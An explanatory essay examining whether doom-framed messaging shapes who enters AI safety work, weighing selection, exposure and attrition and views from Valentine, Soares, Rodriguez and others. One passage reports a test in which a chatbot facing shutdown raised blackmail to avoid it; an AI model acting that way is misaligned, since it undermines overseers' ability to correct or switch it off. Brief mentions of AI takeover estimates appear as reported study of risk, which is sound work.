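# How doom-framed messaging affects who enters AI safety work

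## How a message can shape who enters a field

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main concern is that companies will build systems that are more capable than people at most work and pursue goals nobody intended, and that their makers will be unable to correct them or switch them off. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some people in the field think that failing at it could kill everyone. They have taken that warning to growing audiences, and it is now the first thing many newcomers hear about AI safety, in a video, a podcast or a book.

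Some critics suspect that warnings about everyone dying appeal most to people who are frightened, looking for a cause or in a rush, and lead engineers who would have enjoyed the technical problems to work on something else.

### Who works on AI safety

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has steered many people into AI safety, divides the work into technical and policy approaches in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Technical researchers test what a model can do and what it tends to do (evaluation), and study its internal workings to learn how it reaches a decision (interpretability). They also design ways to monitor and confine models, so that even a model that behaves badly could do little damage. Policy people work on auditing standards, liability law, controls on computing hardware and agreements between countries. The field also includes communicators, who explain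 the subject to the public, and operations staff, who hire people, run events and handle payroll.

Nobody has a reliable count of people working on AI safety. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400, up from an earlier estimate of 300. A 2025 count found about 1,100, with some 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. 80,000 Hours cites that total but suspects it is too low, because it covers only organisations that openly brand themselves as AI safety. It would miss a university group that makes models more reliable but never uses the label. 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

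Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, written for Bloomberg, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but she based this on how AI companies staff their safety roles. By contrast, 80,000 Hours says that it alone has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers towards AI risk, which is nearly the whole 2025 count of 1,100. The figure is self-reported and some of those people will have left again, but it is more consistent with "a few thousand" than with 1,100.

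In a field this small, a few hundred recruits of one temperament would be noticeable. Close to half of the people in the 2025 count do something other than technical work, so the curious machine-learning researcher is the wrong standard for many jobs, such as lobbyist or video producer.

### From a first video to a job

People who enter AI safety usually start by watching or reading something about it. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the founder of a training programme for online creators says that many people, himself included, first encountered the field through the YouTube channel AI in Context, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or the video maker Rob Miles. Newcomers often then take an introductory course, much of it reading and discussion, followed by a fellowship, which is weeks or months of supervised work, usually with a stipend. For example,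 the software company AE Studio offered six people eight weeks of paid, remote alignment research in its call for the *AIAF Fellowship 2026*.

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes of this kind for people outside the usual academic and company routes. Several are specifically for career-changers, and most require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications. They run once or twice a year with short application windows, so people who are ready to apply may have to wait for the next round.

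The last step is a job at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government body. Many people never get one, and the best-known fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reviewed the public project lists of four fellowships to see what work the field was backing new researchers to do. By then he had spent some months applying for AI safety jobs, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

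The Frame Fellowship, the programme for creators, belongs at the beginning of this route. Its first round ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026. The notice advertising it, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, a stipend and mentoring to "storytellers shaping how the world understands AI’s risks and future". The organisers took 11 people from more than 150 applicants. By the founder's count, the group published over 260 pieces in eight weeks, with an estimated seven million views.

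Fellows had to devote 60% of their output in those weeks to AI's effects on society, according to an April 2026 Philadelphia Inquirer story, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. At the closing event they heard from Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at the AI company Anthropic who now runs a research non-profit. Ladish said he opens conversations with strangers in bars and airports by saying, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told them about a video that had flopped. It covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid it. Spartz found a detail deep in the research paper that let him change "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

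Advocacy groups have a reason to pay online creators, who can reach far more people than the groups do themselves. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. One of its joint videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

Some of the videos that reach people this way are about work rather than death. Videos on workplace automation also counted towards the 60%, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work. *Meet the Fellows* introduces the second round, which has 14 members and runs from September to November 2026. They include a software engineer leaving Oracle to make long technical explainers and a man with a doctorate in AI whose explainers put facts first. Another fellow is working with MATS, a well-known research fellowship,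 to widen its supply of applicants, so at least one fellow directly connects online video to research recruitment.

The organisers mostly count attention, though. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, the early pitch for such a scheme, Mox argued that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That may well be good value, but the figure doesn't show how many of Spartz's ten million viewers went on to take a course, or what sort of people they were.

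### Doom framing and technical framing

Ladish's opening line is a short example of doom framing, which presents AI mainly as a likely, near-term cause of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Technical framing presents AI safety mainly as a set of research problems about how AI systems behave. OpenAI (2026) used technical framing to announce a fellowship for outside researchers. It sought applicants interested in "safety questions that matter for existing and future systems" and listed robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents among its priority areas.

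Ladish's sentence does not strictly meet the definition. It is alarming, but he used "might" rather than "likely" and gave no date. Tone, stated probability and stated deadline are separate features of a message, and writers combine them in different ways.

The 80,000 Hours guide, for example, presents frightening numbers in the calm tone of a literature review. It reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and later at above 10%. Reviewers of his work gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Despite the guide's calm tone, a reader can finish it with a higher p(doom) than Ladish's acquaintance at the bar.

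Deadlines vary just as much. They depend on a person's timelines, the field's term for estimates of how soon AI will match or surpass people at most work. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at ">10% within the next decade". He added that he thinks the risk from current models is low. Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, gave a deadline but no probability in the title of a post from the same month, September 2026, "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything". In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, an appeal to career-changers, Rodriguez was more exact about time and warned of a possible point of no return within 12 to 18 months.

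An alarmed video and a sober fellowship notice differ in all three features, so a difference in who responds could come from any of them. Separating the features also matters for honesty. A researcher who believes the risk is 30% can use a calmer tone without misleading anyone, but she would mislead people if she said it was 3% to make the work sound more inviting.

Who hears a message also depends on where it circulates, so much of the sorting happens before anyone reacts to the wording. Oganah told the Inquirer that about 70% of her followers are women, many of them in the African diaspora, and that they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. A call for people with a strong machine-learning background circulates among people who have one. Public attention to extinction risk also changes. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety,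 had found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, which would make anyone who changed careers over it unusual. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* puts the post's views at over 170 million. People who respond to a doom message after that may be more typical of the public than those who responded before.

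### Three routes to an anxious workforce

If the members of a running club are leaner than their neighbours, there are at least three possible explanations, and weighing the members once won't show which is right. Lean people may have been more likely to join. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises because different people joined them, whether they chose the group or somebody in charge chose them. Running may have made the members leaner. This is an exposure effect, which in a profession means a change in people caused by the message or the work after they encounter it. Or the heavier members may have quit. This is attrition, in which people leave and so change the make-up of the group that remains.

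The same thing can happen with anxiety in AI safety. Suppose 20% of the people suited to the work are prone to anxiety, and a survey of the workforce finds that 40% are.

- A frightening message may have drawn in 100 people of whom 40 were anxious already (selection).
- An ordinary 100 may have come in, 20 of them anxious, and the message or the work may then have made another 20 anxious (exposure).
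- The same ordinary 100 may have come in, and 50 of the calm ones may have left for other jobs, which leaves 20 anxious people among 50 (attrition).

The survey result is 40% in every case, but the message affected who entered only in the first. Attrition can also hide a selection effect. If 40 of 100 entrants are anxious and 25 of those 40 leave with burnout (exhaustion and loss of motivation from prolonged strain at work), 15 of the remaining 75 people are anxious. That is 20%, so the workforce looks normal.

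A one-time survey of people already in the field therefore cannot show how a message affected who entered. A researcher would need to know what people were like before they encountered the message, and to track those who left. Even then, most entrants will have encountered both framings by the time they have a job, because the video that first interested them and the fellowship call they answered usually have quite different styles.

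### Anxious, ideological, urgency-driven

The complaint about doom framing also conflates three kinds of recruit, who may be different people. Anxious entrants are high in neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and distress. Ideological entrants arrive committed to a conclusion about what AI will do, or what society must do about it, and are slow to give it up when the evidence turns against it. Urgency-driven entrants join mainly because they believe there is very little time left. An anxious person may have no fixed opinions about AI, and urgency-driven people may be calm. An employer could use a personality questionnaire to identify anxious entrants, but it would be little help in identifying the other two groups.

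People drawn to the field by doom-framed messages can still be curious and skilled. Psychologists score neuroticism separately from openness to experience, the trait nearest to curiosity, and a person can be high in both. A grim forecast is not by itself a sign of ideology. Hubinger does technical research for a living and distinguishes between today's models and the ones he fears, as one would hope from someone following the evidence. People who enter in a hurry can also do useful work. After reading AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, the founder of the Frame Fellowship turned down a six-figure consulting job and moved to the first place he could find in the Bay Area. Within months he was organising events and campaigns for creators, and he then started the fellowship. This is a single case, told by the man himself, and he went into communication rather than research.

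The complaint that a frightening message brings in anxious people instead of curious ones also assumes that the field loses curious people. Such a message could double the number of anxious applicants without reducing the number of curious ones. It replaces curious people only if it puts them off applying or if anxious applicants take places that curious ones would otherwise have had.

There are three main views on doom framing. One is that it attracts anxious, ideological and hurried people. Another is that recruits should hear plainly how bad things could be. The third is that screening and working conditions matter more than the message. No known study has followed recruits from the first message they encountered to the work they ended up doing, so the debate depends on four narrower questions: whether people in AI safety are unusually anxious and were anxious before they joined, what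 happens to people who change careers in a hurry, which framings appeal to machine-learning researchers, and what recruitment experiments in other fields show.

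## The view that doom framing attracts anxious, ideological and hurried people

Critics of doom framing make several independent arguments. Some are about the people who respond to a frightening message: how fearful they are, what they hope to gain, what they already believe and how much they know about machine learning. Others are about how haste affects people once they enter the field.

### Fear

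Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, makes the argument about fear as a former insider. In 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking and attracted people who worried about AI. He left in 2018. In his profile on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, he writes that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

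In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, Valentine suggested how other people might come to do the same. An infant might suffer something painful before it has any words for it, and the pain might stay with the adult as a sense that the world itself is horrifying. That adult then hears that AI may kill everyone, which gives the horror a cause that clever people take seriously. When they agree that it is terrifying, the adult feels heard but not comforted, and so has to raise the alarm again, louder. A community of such people would grow steadily more frightened, and its members would believe they were following the evidence. Valentine offered this as one plausible story and said he was not sure it was true. His father's simpler explanation was that people who can't face their own deaths see the end of the world everywhere, so every generation has its own apocalypse.

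Either story would produce a selection effect, because the message about AI would attract people who were already afraid. But much of Valentine's complaint in the same post is about the effect of exposure to frightening messages, which would wear out calm recruits too. He says that for about two decades people worried about AI have tried to frighten others into giving money, frightening more people or, sometimes, doing alignment research. He thinks that makes sense in a burning house, but in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves everyone just as trapped and also exhausted.

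His own history doesn't fit well with the view that doom framing selects for anxious people. By 2012 he had spent about ten years trying to save the world. He joined the community around LessWrong in 2011 and remembers it as hopeful, with people coming to the first CFAR workshops at least partly because they were excited about what they might achieve. He later diagnosed himself as hooked on fear, but he had joined when the message was much more hopeful, so a calmer pitch would probably not have kept him out.

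Many readers did not recognise themselves in the diagnosis. Valentine had made it more bluntly in an earlier post, "Here's the exit", and critics objected that he was generalising from his own mind. In the replies to the 2025 post, one reader who considers an AI catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible said they weren't scared by default, but occasionally felt stressed when an AI company did something startling. Another had been working about as hard as possible since 2015 and expected to work similarly hard if AI were five years closer or 15 years further off. So people can hold alarming beliefs without constantly feeling alarmed. The replies don't show how common this is, since people who burned out and left are less likely to reply.

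One commenter proposed identifying frightened people by comparing what they pay attention to with what matters for solving the problem. The commenter thought that timelines have more emotional pull than strategic importance, and that the reverse is true of technical interpretability research. People who engage with AI risk for emotional reasons should therefore spend too much time on forecasts. The commenter believed that others think strategically, but guessed that the emotional group was the majority.

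Someone could run that test by counting what people read, write and work on, but the results would be hard to interpret. A person deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate has a good practical reason to care about timelines, and interpretability attracts people who like puzzles whether or not it is the most useful work.

Another commenter attributed the appeal of doom more to avoidance than to trauma. On this view, people who believe the world is about to end can stop caring about overdue bills and dirty dishes, and can feel brave for facing the apocalypse while avoiding everything else. This seems quite plausible for the audience of doom videos, but less convincing for the AI safety workforce, because people who avoid everyday tasks are probably less likely to finish a fellowship application.

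Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, gives another reason to doubt that anxious people make up most of those under strain. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has always been a worrier, but he expects constant vigilance to be common in this work among people of many other temperaments too, because the problems feel so large and people feel responsible for them.

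### Special knowledge and its rewards

Greenberg also described an attraction unrelated to dread. He called the belief that you have special knowledge, important to the fate of the world, "an incredibly attractive idea". He added that the work can give a life meaning and that the shared ideas connect people to a community. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had felt this attraction herself, as a kind of high, when she first came to believe in existential risks. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, she had a chance to do something about it, and the ideas were as absorbing as a good science fiction novel. Therapists who treat people in this line of work told her the experience was common.

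A recruit who enters this way would be excited, and might be harder to argue with than an anxious one. An anxious person has good reason to welcome good news about AI, while someone whose friends, purpose and sense of being ahead of the crowd depend on AI being dangerous could lose a lot by changing their mind. The attraction of special knowledge could therefore produce ideological entrants, although Greenberg did not go that far and said that it attracts people in many other domains.

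The appeal of knowing something that others don't attracts people to true ideas as well. A doctor who notices the first cases of a new disease has special knowledge, and nobody thinks worse of her for finding it exciting. The appeal should also fade as the knowledge spreads. Now that so many people have seen Jacob Coxon's warning, believing that AI could kill everyone no longer sets a person apart much. People who want special knowledge may now do better with the technical details, so a technical message could attract them too.

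Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, emphasises more worldly rewards. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to his newsletter's readers, he asked why people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, which he regards as closer to science fiction than to science, and listed several incentives. Companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to impose rules that burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs can impress investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Politicians and companies can present themselves as saviours, and some people hope to sell help with complying with new rules. Fear is also an easy way to get attention. Ng says he has seen people begin with mild statements, become more alarmist after receiving some praise, and then keep going because they wanted to be consistent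 with what they had said.

The usual reply is that AI safety is a poor way to get rich or famous. People with the skills for it can generally find other jobs, so their living doesn't depend on the risk staying high. AI developers also have an incentive to play down the risk, because they make more money if the public thinks their products are safe, so anyone who discounts warnings because they benefit the people giving them should discount reassurance for the same reason.

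That reply works fairly well for newcomers, but Ng is mostly describing people who already have a company, a public office or an audience. The gradual slide into alarmism he describes is an exposure effect that happens after people enter the field. It applies best to communicators, who depend on attention. Drew Spartz had a video that flopped, then became a hit after he put "murder" in the title. A creator who learns from such results will make more frightening videos, and those may be the first thing the next newcomer sees.

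To his credit, Ng weakens part of his own case. He says any particular person's motives are hard to guess, that he would rather argue about the merits of policies, and that he himself strongly favours open-source AI.

### Sorting by belief

Valentine worries that frightened people talk each other into agreeing about doom. People in AI safety could also agree if only those who already believed in doom took jobs in the field.

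Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people estimate p(doom), and 500 of them arrive at 1%, 300 at 5% and 200 at 30%. The average is 8%. If only the 200 most worried people go into AI safety, everyone in the field will put the risk at 30%. Their agreement would reflect only who joined, so it would be a mistake to treat it as 200 independent confirmations.

The same sorting distorts the comparison group. People who doubt the field's estimates often point to outsiders, such as professional forecasters or ordinary AI researchers, who tend to be calmer. But the worried members of these groups have left to work on safety. In the example, the 800 who stay behind give an average of 2.5%, which is as misleading as the 30%. Some people in AI safety add to the distortion by urging worried researchers not to work on making AI more capable, since each one who follows that advice leaves the remaining AI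 researchers slightly less worried on average.

So neither group's average can settle how large the risk is. A better survey would record people's estimates before they chose a career and count everyone, including those who went into other work. The arguments about the risk also have to be judged on their merits, regardless of who believes them.

Doom framing probably strengthens the sorting, because it gives people little reason to join unless they accept the alarming conclusion. An engineer who sees a 1% chance that AI kills everyone could join for the technical problems, and her disagreement would be useful inside the field. The risk alone would also justify her choice, since 1% is very large by the standards of any other safety job, and a message that said so plainly might recruit her.

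### Technical skill

Some technically trained sceptics argue that many of the standard arguments for doom persuade only people who lack a grounding in neuroscience or in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. They say that people who know these subjects well tend to be more optimistic. If the sceptics are right, doom framing recruits people who are less able to do the research.

This claim can only be about averages, since some people who know AI well, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, do warn of extinction. Ng's letter in The Batch starts from that fact and offers a theory about incentives to explain it, which he would not have needed if these people were simply uninformed.

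Even as a claim about averages, it relies on a doubtful inference from correlation to cause. People who study deep learning may worry less because they see flaws in the arguments, but optimists may also be more willing to spend years building AI systems, and pessimists more likely to quit. The sceptics accept that this sorting could explain some of the pattern. An expert may also be calm because she has never read the arguments, so studies need to measure knowledge of deep learning and familiarity with safety concepts separately. Worry also may not fall steadily as knowledge rises, since people who know a moderate amount could be calmer than both beginners and leading researchers.

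To separate these explanations, researchers could test a few hundred people's knowledge of deep learning, record their p(doom), and then show the standard arguments to a randomly chosen half. If the sceptics are right, p(doom) should change less among the knowledgeable people, and they should be able to point to specific errors in the arguments that other experts agree are errors. A second study could track whether students' p(doom) falls as they learn deep learning in a course, compared with similar students taking a different course.

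Even if the experiment supported the sceptics, it would not show that doom framing reduces the number of skilled researchers entering the field, because that number also depends on how many people the message reaches. Suppose, hypothetically, that one viewer in ten knows deep learning. A doom video persuades 5% of the viewers who know deep learning and 10% of the others to look for work in AI safety. A technical talk persuades 20% and 1%, respectively.

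| | Audience | Recruits who know deep learning | Other recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical talk | 1,000 | 20 | 9 |
| Doom video | 100,000 | 500 | 9,000 |

The talk is far better per viewer, and most of the people it persuades have the right background. But the doom video persuades 500 people who know deep learning, 25 times as many as the talk, along with 9,000 others, some of whom could learn it or do policy work instead. Someone then has to find those 500 among the rest, and whether that is worth the effort depends on how much larger the video's audience is and how many skilled viewers it permanently put off.

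### Deadlines and the loss of curiosity

The forecasts that reach newcomers give shorter timelines than is typical in the field. When Valentine proposed 2028 as a date for reconsidering the focus on doom, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Another commenter said outsiders naturally took 2027 to 2029 for the standard view because the most aggressive forecasts had their own websites, and AI 2027 also had animations and a YouTube video. Habryka agreed that coverage leaned towards very short timelines and said he would like to see similar projects about longer ones.

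Valentine wondered whether the date in AI 2027 had been chosen to be close enough to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, though it had since lengthened by about a year. He pointed out that a footnote on the front page put the team's median estimates somewhat later than 2027. Even if nobody exaggerates, the public hears first from people with the shortest timelines, because they have the most reason to speak up. Someone who enters the field out of urgency may therefore rush to meet a deadline that most of their future colleagues don't expect.

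The rush can change how newcomers think. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on alignment, wrote a dialogue based on conversations he often has with them. In it, a newcomer is studying machine learning because other people believe it may soon lead to human-level AI. When asked about something fun, the newcomer brings up a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement and suggests it might be a display to scare off predators. The newcomer is really interested in animal behaviour, but has set it aside to make time for machine learning.

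Benson-Tilsen thinks urgency tends to produce something that only looks like thinking, such as repeating arguments from a blog post in answer to familiar questions. He says people who feel they must hurry can also do real thinking, such as asking what science they would need to reach a goal and then doing it. He is not against hard work or working towards a goal, but he thinks even this real thinking can crowd out playful thinking, which people do because something interests them and without having to justify it.

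He thinks this harms research for several reasons. People who play with an idea connect it to more of what they know, so it comes to mind when they need it. They also practice finding good questions, which matters most in a young field without settled methods, where nobody can tell them which problem is the right one. And because people find different things interesting, they explore different ideas. If everyone studies what the same few respected people recommend, they will probably all miss the same things.

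Newcomers can pick up the wrong lesson even from people who give them good advice. Someone may tell a newcomer to keep up other interests but look excited only when the newcomer describes a plan for preventing catastrophe.

Several researchers recognised themselves in this. In the replies to *Please don't throw your mind away*, one recalled deciding to spend the rest of their life on alignment after learning about the language model GPT-3. For about six months they followed whatever was fun, and they credit that kind of work with most of what makes them useful. They then spent two years mostly on "duty", which they said eroded their productivity and judgement. Another said that within seconds of having any new idea, they would ask whether it would have an impact. The answer was nearly always "probably not", so they dropped ideas that might have become good ones with a few days' work.

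The first of those stories is evidence both for and against this view. This person entered the field after suddenly becoming convinced that alignment mattered more than anything, and they were at their most playful immediately afterwards. Their curiosity faded later, under a sense of obligation. Another reader, who did not mention AI, lost their curiosity in adolescence when they came to feel that all learning had to serve a goal. A third said that caring deeply about a goal is enough to make someone judge every idea by its usefulness, even without social pressure. These accounts suggest an exposure effect that any demanding cause might have, and a calmer recruitment message would not remove it if the workplace stayed the same.

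Some readers thought the post overstated its case. One called the title hyperbole, since a person who lives entirely by goals still has a mind. Others found it convenient that so many of the examples of fun involved mathematics and physics, the hobbies that clever people are supposed to have. One argued that some people do good urgent thinking and can reasonably choose to play less. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and hoped that such people could be as intense as they liked if others felt less pressure to imitate them. He considered it perfectly sane to skip a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent, but he was alarmed by people who stopped thinking about things they were curious about because they couldn't see how it would help.

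### Recruiting for the other side

A warning about powerful AI may also persuade an ambitious listener to build it. Valentine criticises his former organisation, CFAR, on these grounds, saying that its main contribution was arguably its role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. A commenter added that OpenAI's founders had meant to prevent a loss of human control, but that the company had arguably done more than any other organisation to bring it about.

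The same commenter, who works with language models professionally, believed that a single breakthrough might close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI, but would not say what it was. They wanted to be credible enough to make a few clever people stop, but not so specific that readers would become interested in AI jobs.

These are passing remarks, and neither person traces a particular decision back to a particular warning. Musk might have backed an AI company anyway. AI products have also since shown the public what AI can do, so a warning today reveals much less than it did in 2015. To support the claim, someone would need to ask the founders and early staff of AI companies what first drew them in, and count how many mention a warning about extinction.

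If this view is right, counts of people who joined AI safety would leave out anyone who went elsewhere because doom framing put them off. Technical framing carries a similar risk, because a course that teaches people how to make models safer by understanding how they work also gives them skills that AI companies will pay for.

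## The view that recruits should be told plainly how bad it could be

People who think AI may well kill everyone within a few years have a simple reason to tell recruits so. They believe it, and it is why the job exists. An engineer considering leaving a well-paid post needs to know how her future colleagues see the danger, because the sacrifice might make sense at one level of risk and not at another. If they privately put the chance of catastrophe at 50% but tell her only that alignment is a fascinating young field, she may turn down work she would have chosen had she known. Or she may accept it and find out in her first week, when she will be just as frightened but will already have given up her old job.

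### Candour about the danger

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that plain warnings also work better than soft ones. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat the belief as shameful.

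Soares thinks people also notice when a proposal doesn't match the fear behind it. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California bill, to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and that only rules with real force would prevent it. The bill more or less asked AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares argues that politicians took it for an attempt to protect established companies from competitors, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for so little. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both readings.

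He was writing mainly about policy, but one of his examples of timid speech applies directly to recruits. In it, someone who fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) talks instead about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. A keen listener might then spend a career on bioweapons, which the speaker regards as a side issue.

Soares's main evidence is the response to his book. He and his co-author asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Few famous people replied to their cold emails, and most people who work in AI, the group that matters most for technical recruitment, declined to comment. Some may have kept quiet because of their employers, but their silence is little evidence that bluntness persuades them. Praising a book also takes much less commitment than changing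 careers.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a message, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence put people off. He judges speakers by whether they have named the core problem as they see it, not by whether they have caused as much worry as they can. Some of his readers wanted to refine the advice. One, who doesn't believe that everyone will die, said people should work out what they do believe and say it without shame. Another warned against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners may take the speaker for an ideologue and find it harder to ask why. A third noticed that Soares's examples of good messaging stated what the speaker thinks, which leaves the listener free to disagree. A pitch in that form might attract fewer ideological entrants than a slogan would, since it invites argument from the start.

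### Alarm among senior researchers

Some people who run technical safety work are alarmed themselves. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was worried about AI systems improving themselves to that level, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

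*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg also cautions that a claim can spread widely whether or not it is true, so the huge audience for Coxon's post doesn't make it more credible than earlier warnings.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a still higher figure that autumn. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped they would do better, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

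Safety researchers' views can't be generalized to skilled researchers as a whole, and these statements don't show which message first drew Hubinger or Christiano to the field. But a newcomer to Hubinger's team would be working for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and a job advert that described the work only as a set of puzzles would leave that out.

The same standard of honesty limits what alarmed people may say. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, but a recruiter whose estimate was 15% would mislead people by saying that AI will probably kill them. Following Soares's advice would therefore mean toning down some doom-framed messages, including any video whose title is more frightening than what its maker believes.

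### An appeal with a deadline

80,000 Hours published its most direct call for career-changers, subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety", on 30 November 2026. Rodriguez addressed it to people who were scared and thought superintelligence might be only a year or two away. Many had listened to the organisation's podcast for years and were still building skills and experience, or had never felt ready to switch. Others worked on global health or animal welfare. When such people had asked her whether they should move to AI safety, she had said something like "Yeah, maybe", because many of them were already doing important work, but she said she would no longer hedge.

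She asked anyone who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for multiple jobs before Christmas, which was less than four weeks away. She also asked people working on other causes to stop, which she said was extremely painful to ask, and told them they could return to that work later if the world got through this.

Her main reason was that AI companies were getting close to handing AI development over to their own models, with only a handful of people involved. If progress then sped up as much as some experts expected, companies could soon have systems that nobody could control or switch off. She mentioned the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade and now thought AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. She also argued that waiting even a month would waste a good part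 of whatever time was left.

Rodriguez also gave reasons for hope. California had begun to require the biggest AI companies to report on how they manage risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had started to let in independent evaluators. Safety organisations had money but couldn't find the right people. Her advice on what to do relied on Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at the funder Coefficient Giving. Zabel recommended influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move very fast, or doing safety research that can produce results quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended.

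She was frank about the applicants' chances. Employers want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and she said she could barely keep up with it herself, even working on it full-time. Applicants might hear nothing back and take the silence personally. She recalled that some of her lowest points in her twenties came while she was applying for jobs like these. Her colleagues who advise career-changers had told her that people fairly often drop out when they see how much work the move takes. She recommended online courses, writing and side projects as ways into the field, and suggested starting with a single application, conversation or evening of reading. She said that even people who never got a job would know they had tried their best.

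The appeal is unusually honest for a recruitment message, because the speaker gives their real reasons and warns people that they may fail. The speaker also deliberately seeks people motivated by urgency. A critic could reasonably call the appeal a filter for frightened people, since the speaker opens by telling everyone else that it isn't for them. But the intended listeners were already alarmed, and many had spent years thinking about how to do the most good, so the appeal is a poor guide to how a warning affects people new to the issue. It might lead worried people to start working on AI safety without much changing who is worried.

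80,000 Hours has also recruited in a calmer tone. *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, by a writer who had previously written mostly about religion and medieval history, tells readers that they probably have skills the field needs, whether in marketing, event planning or government. If 80,000 Hours recorded which piece prompted each person to seek advice and followed those people for a couple of years, it could compare those who responded to an alarmed message with those who responded to a calm one. The two groups would still differ in other ways, because the pieces address different readers.

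### Interesting work that does little about the danger

Critics of doom framing worry that it drives curious people away, while some people who favour plain warnings worry about what newcomers will work on. When about 28 machine-learning researchers read a set of introductions to AI safety, the pieces most direct about existential risk seemed to be among the less popular. Someone who discussed the results accepted that gentler introductions might persuade more people, but feared that those people would work on topics with less bearing on human survival.

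Suppose a researcher joins because the inner workings of language models fascinate her. If it turns out that her line of research would not help with a system more capable than people, she has no strong reason to leave it, because it still fascinates her. A colleague who joined to prevent extinction would have a reason to switch, even to something duller.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that most of the field has already drifted like this. He compares it to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. He imagines two recent computer science graduates entering the field. Alice tries to find a way to make a model reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she moves to governance. Bob works on debate,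 in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He has some toy results to show, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something, but they can't easily tell whether it will help anyone survive. When this happens across the whole field, most people end up working on whatever is easy.

In that story the drift comes from attrition and funding, and the same message could have drawn in both Alice and Bob. Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns within seconds to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by hoping that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

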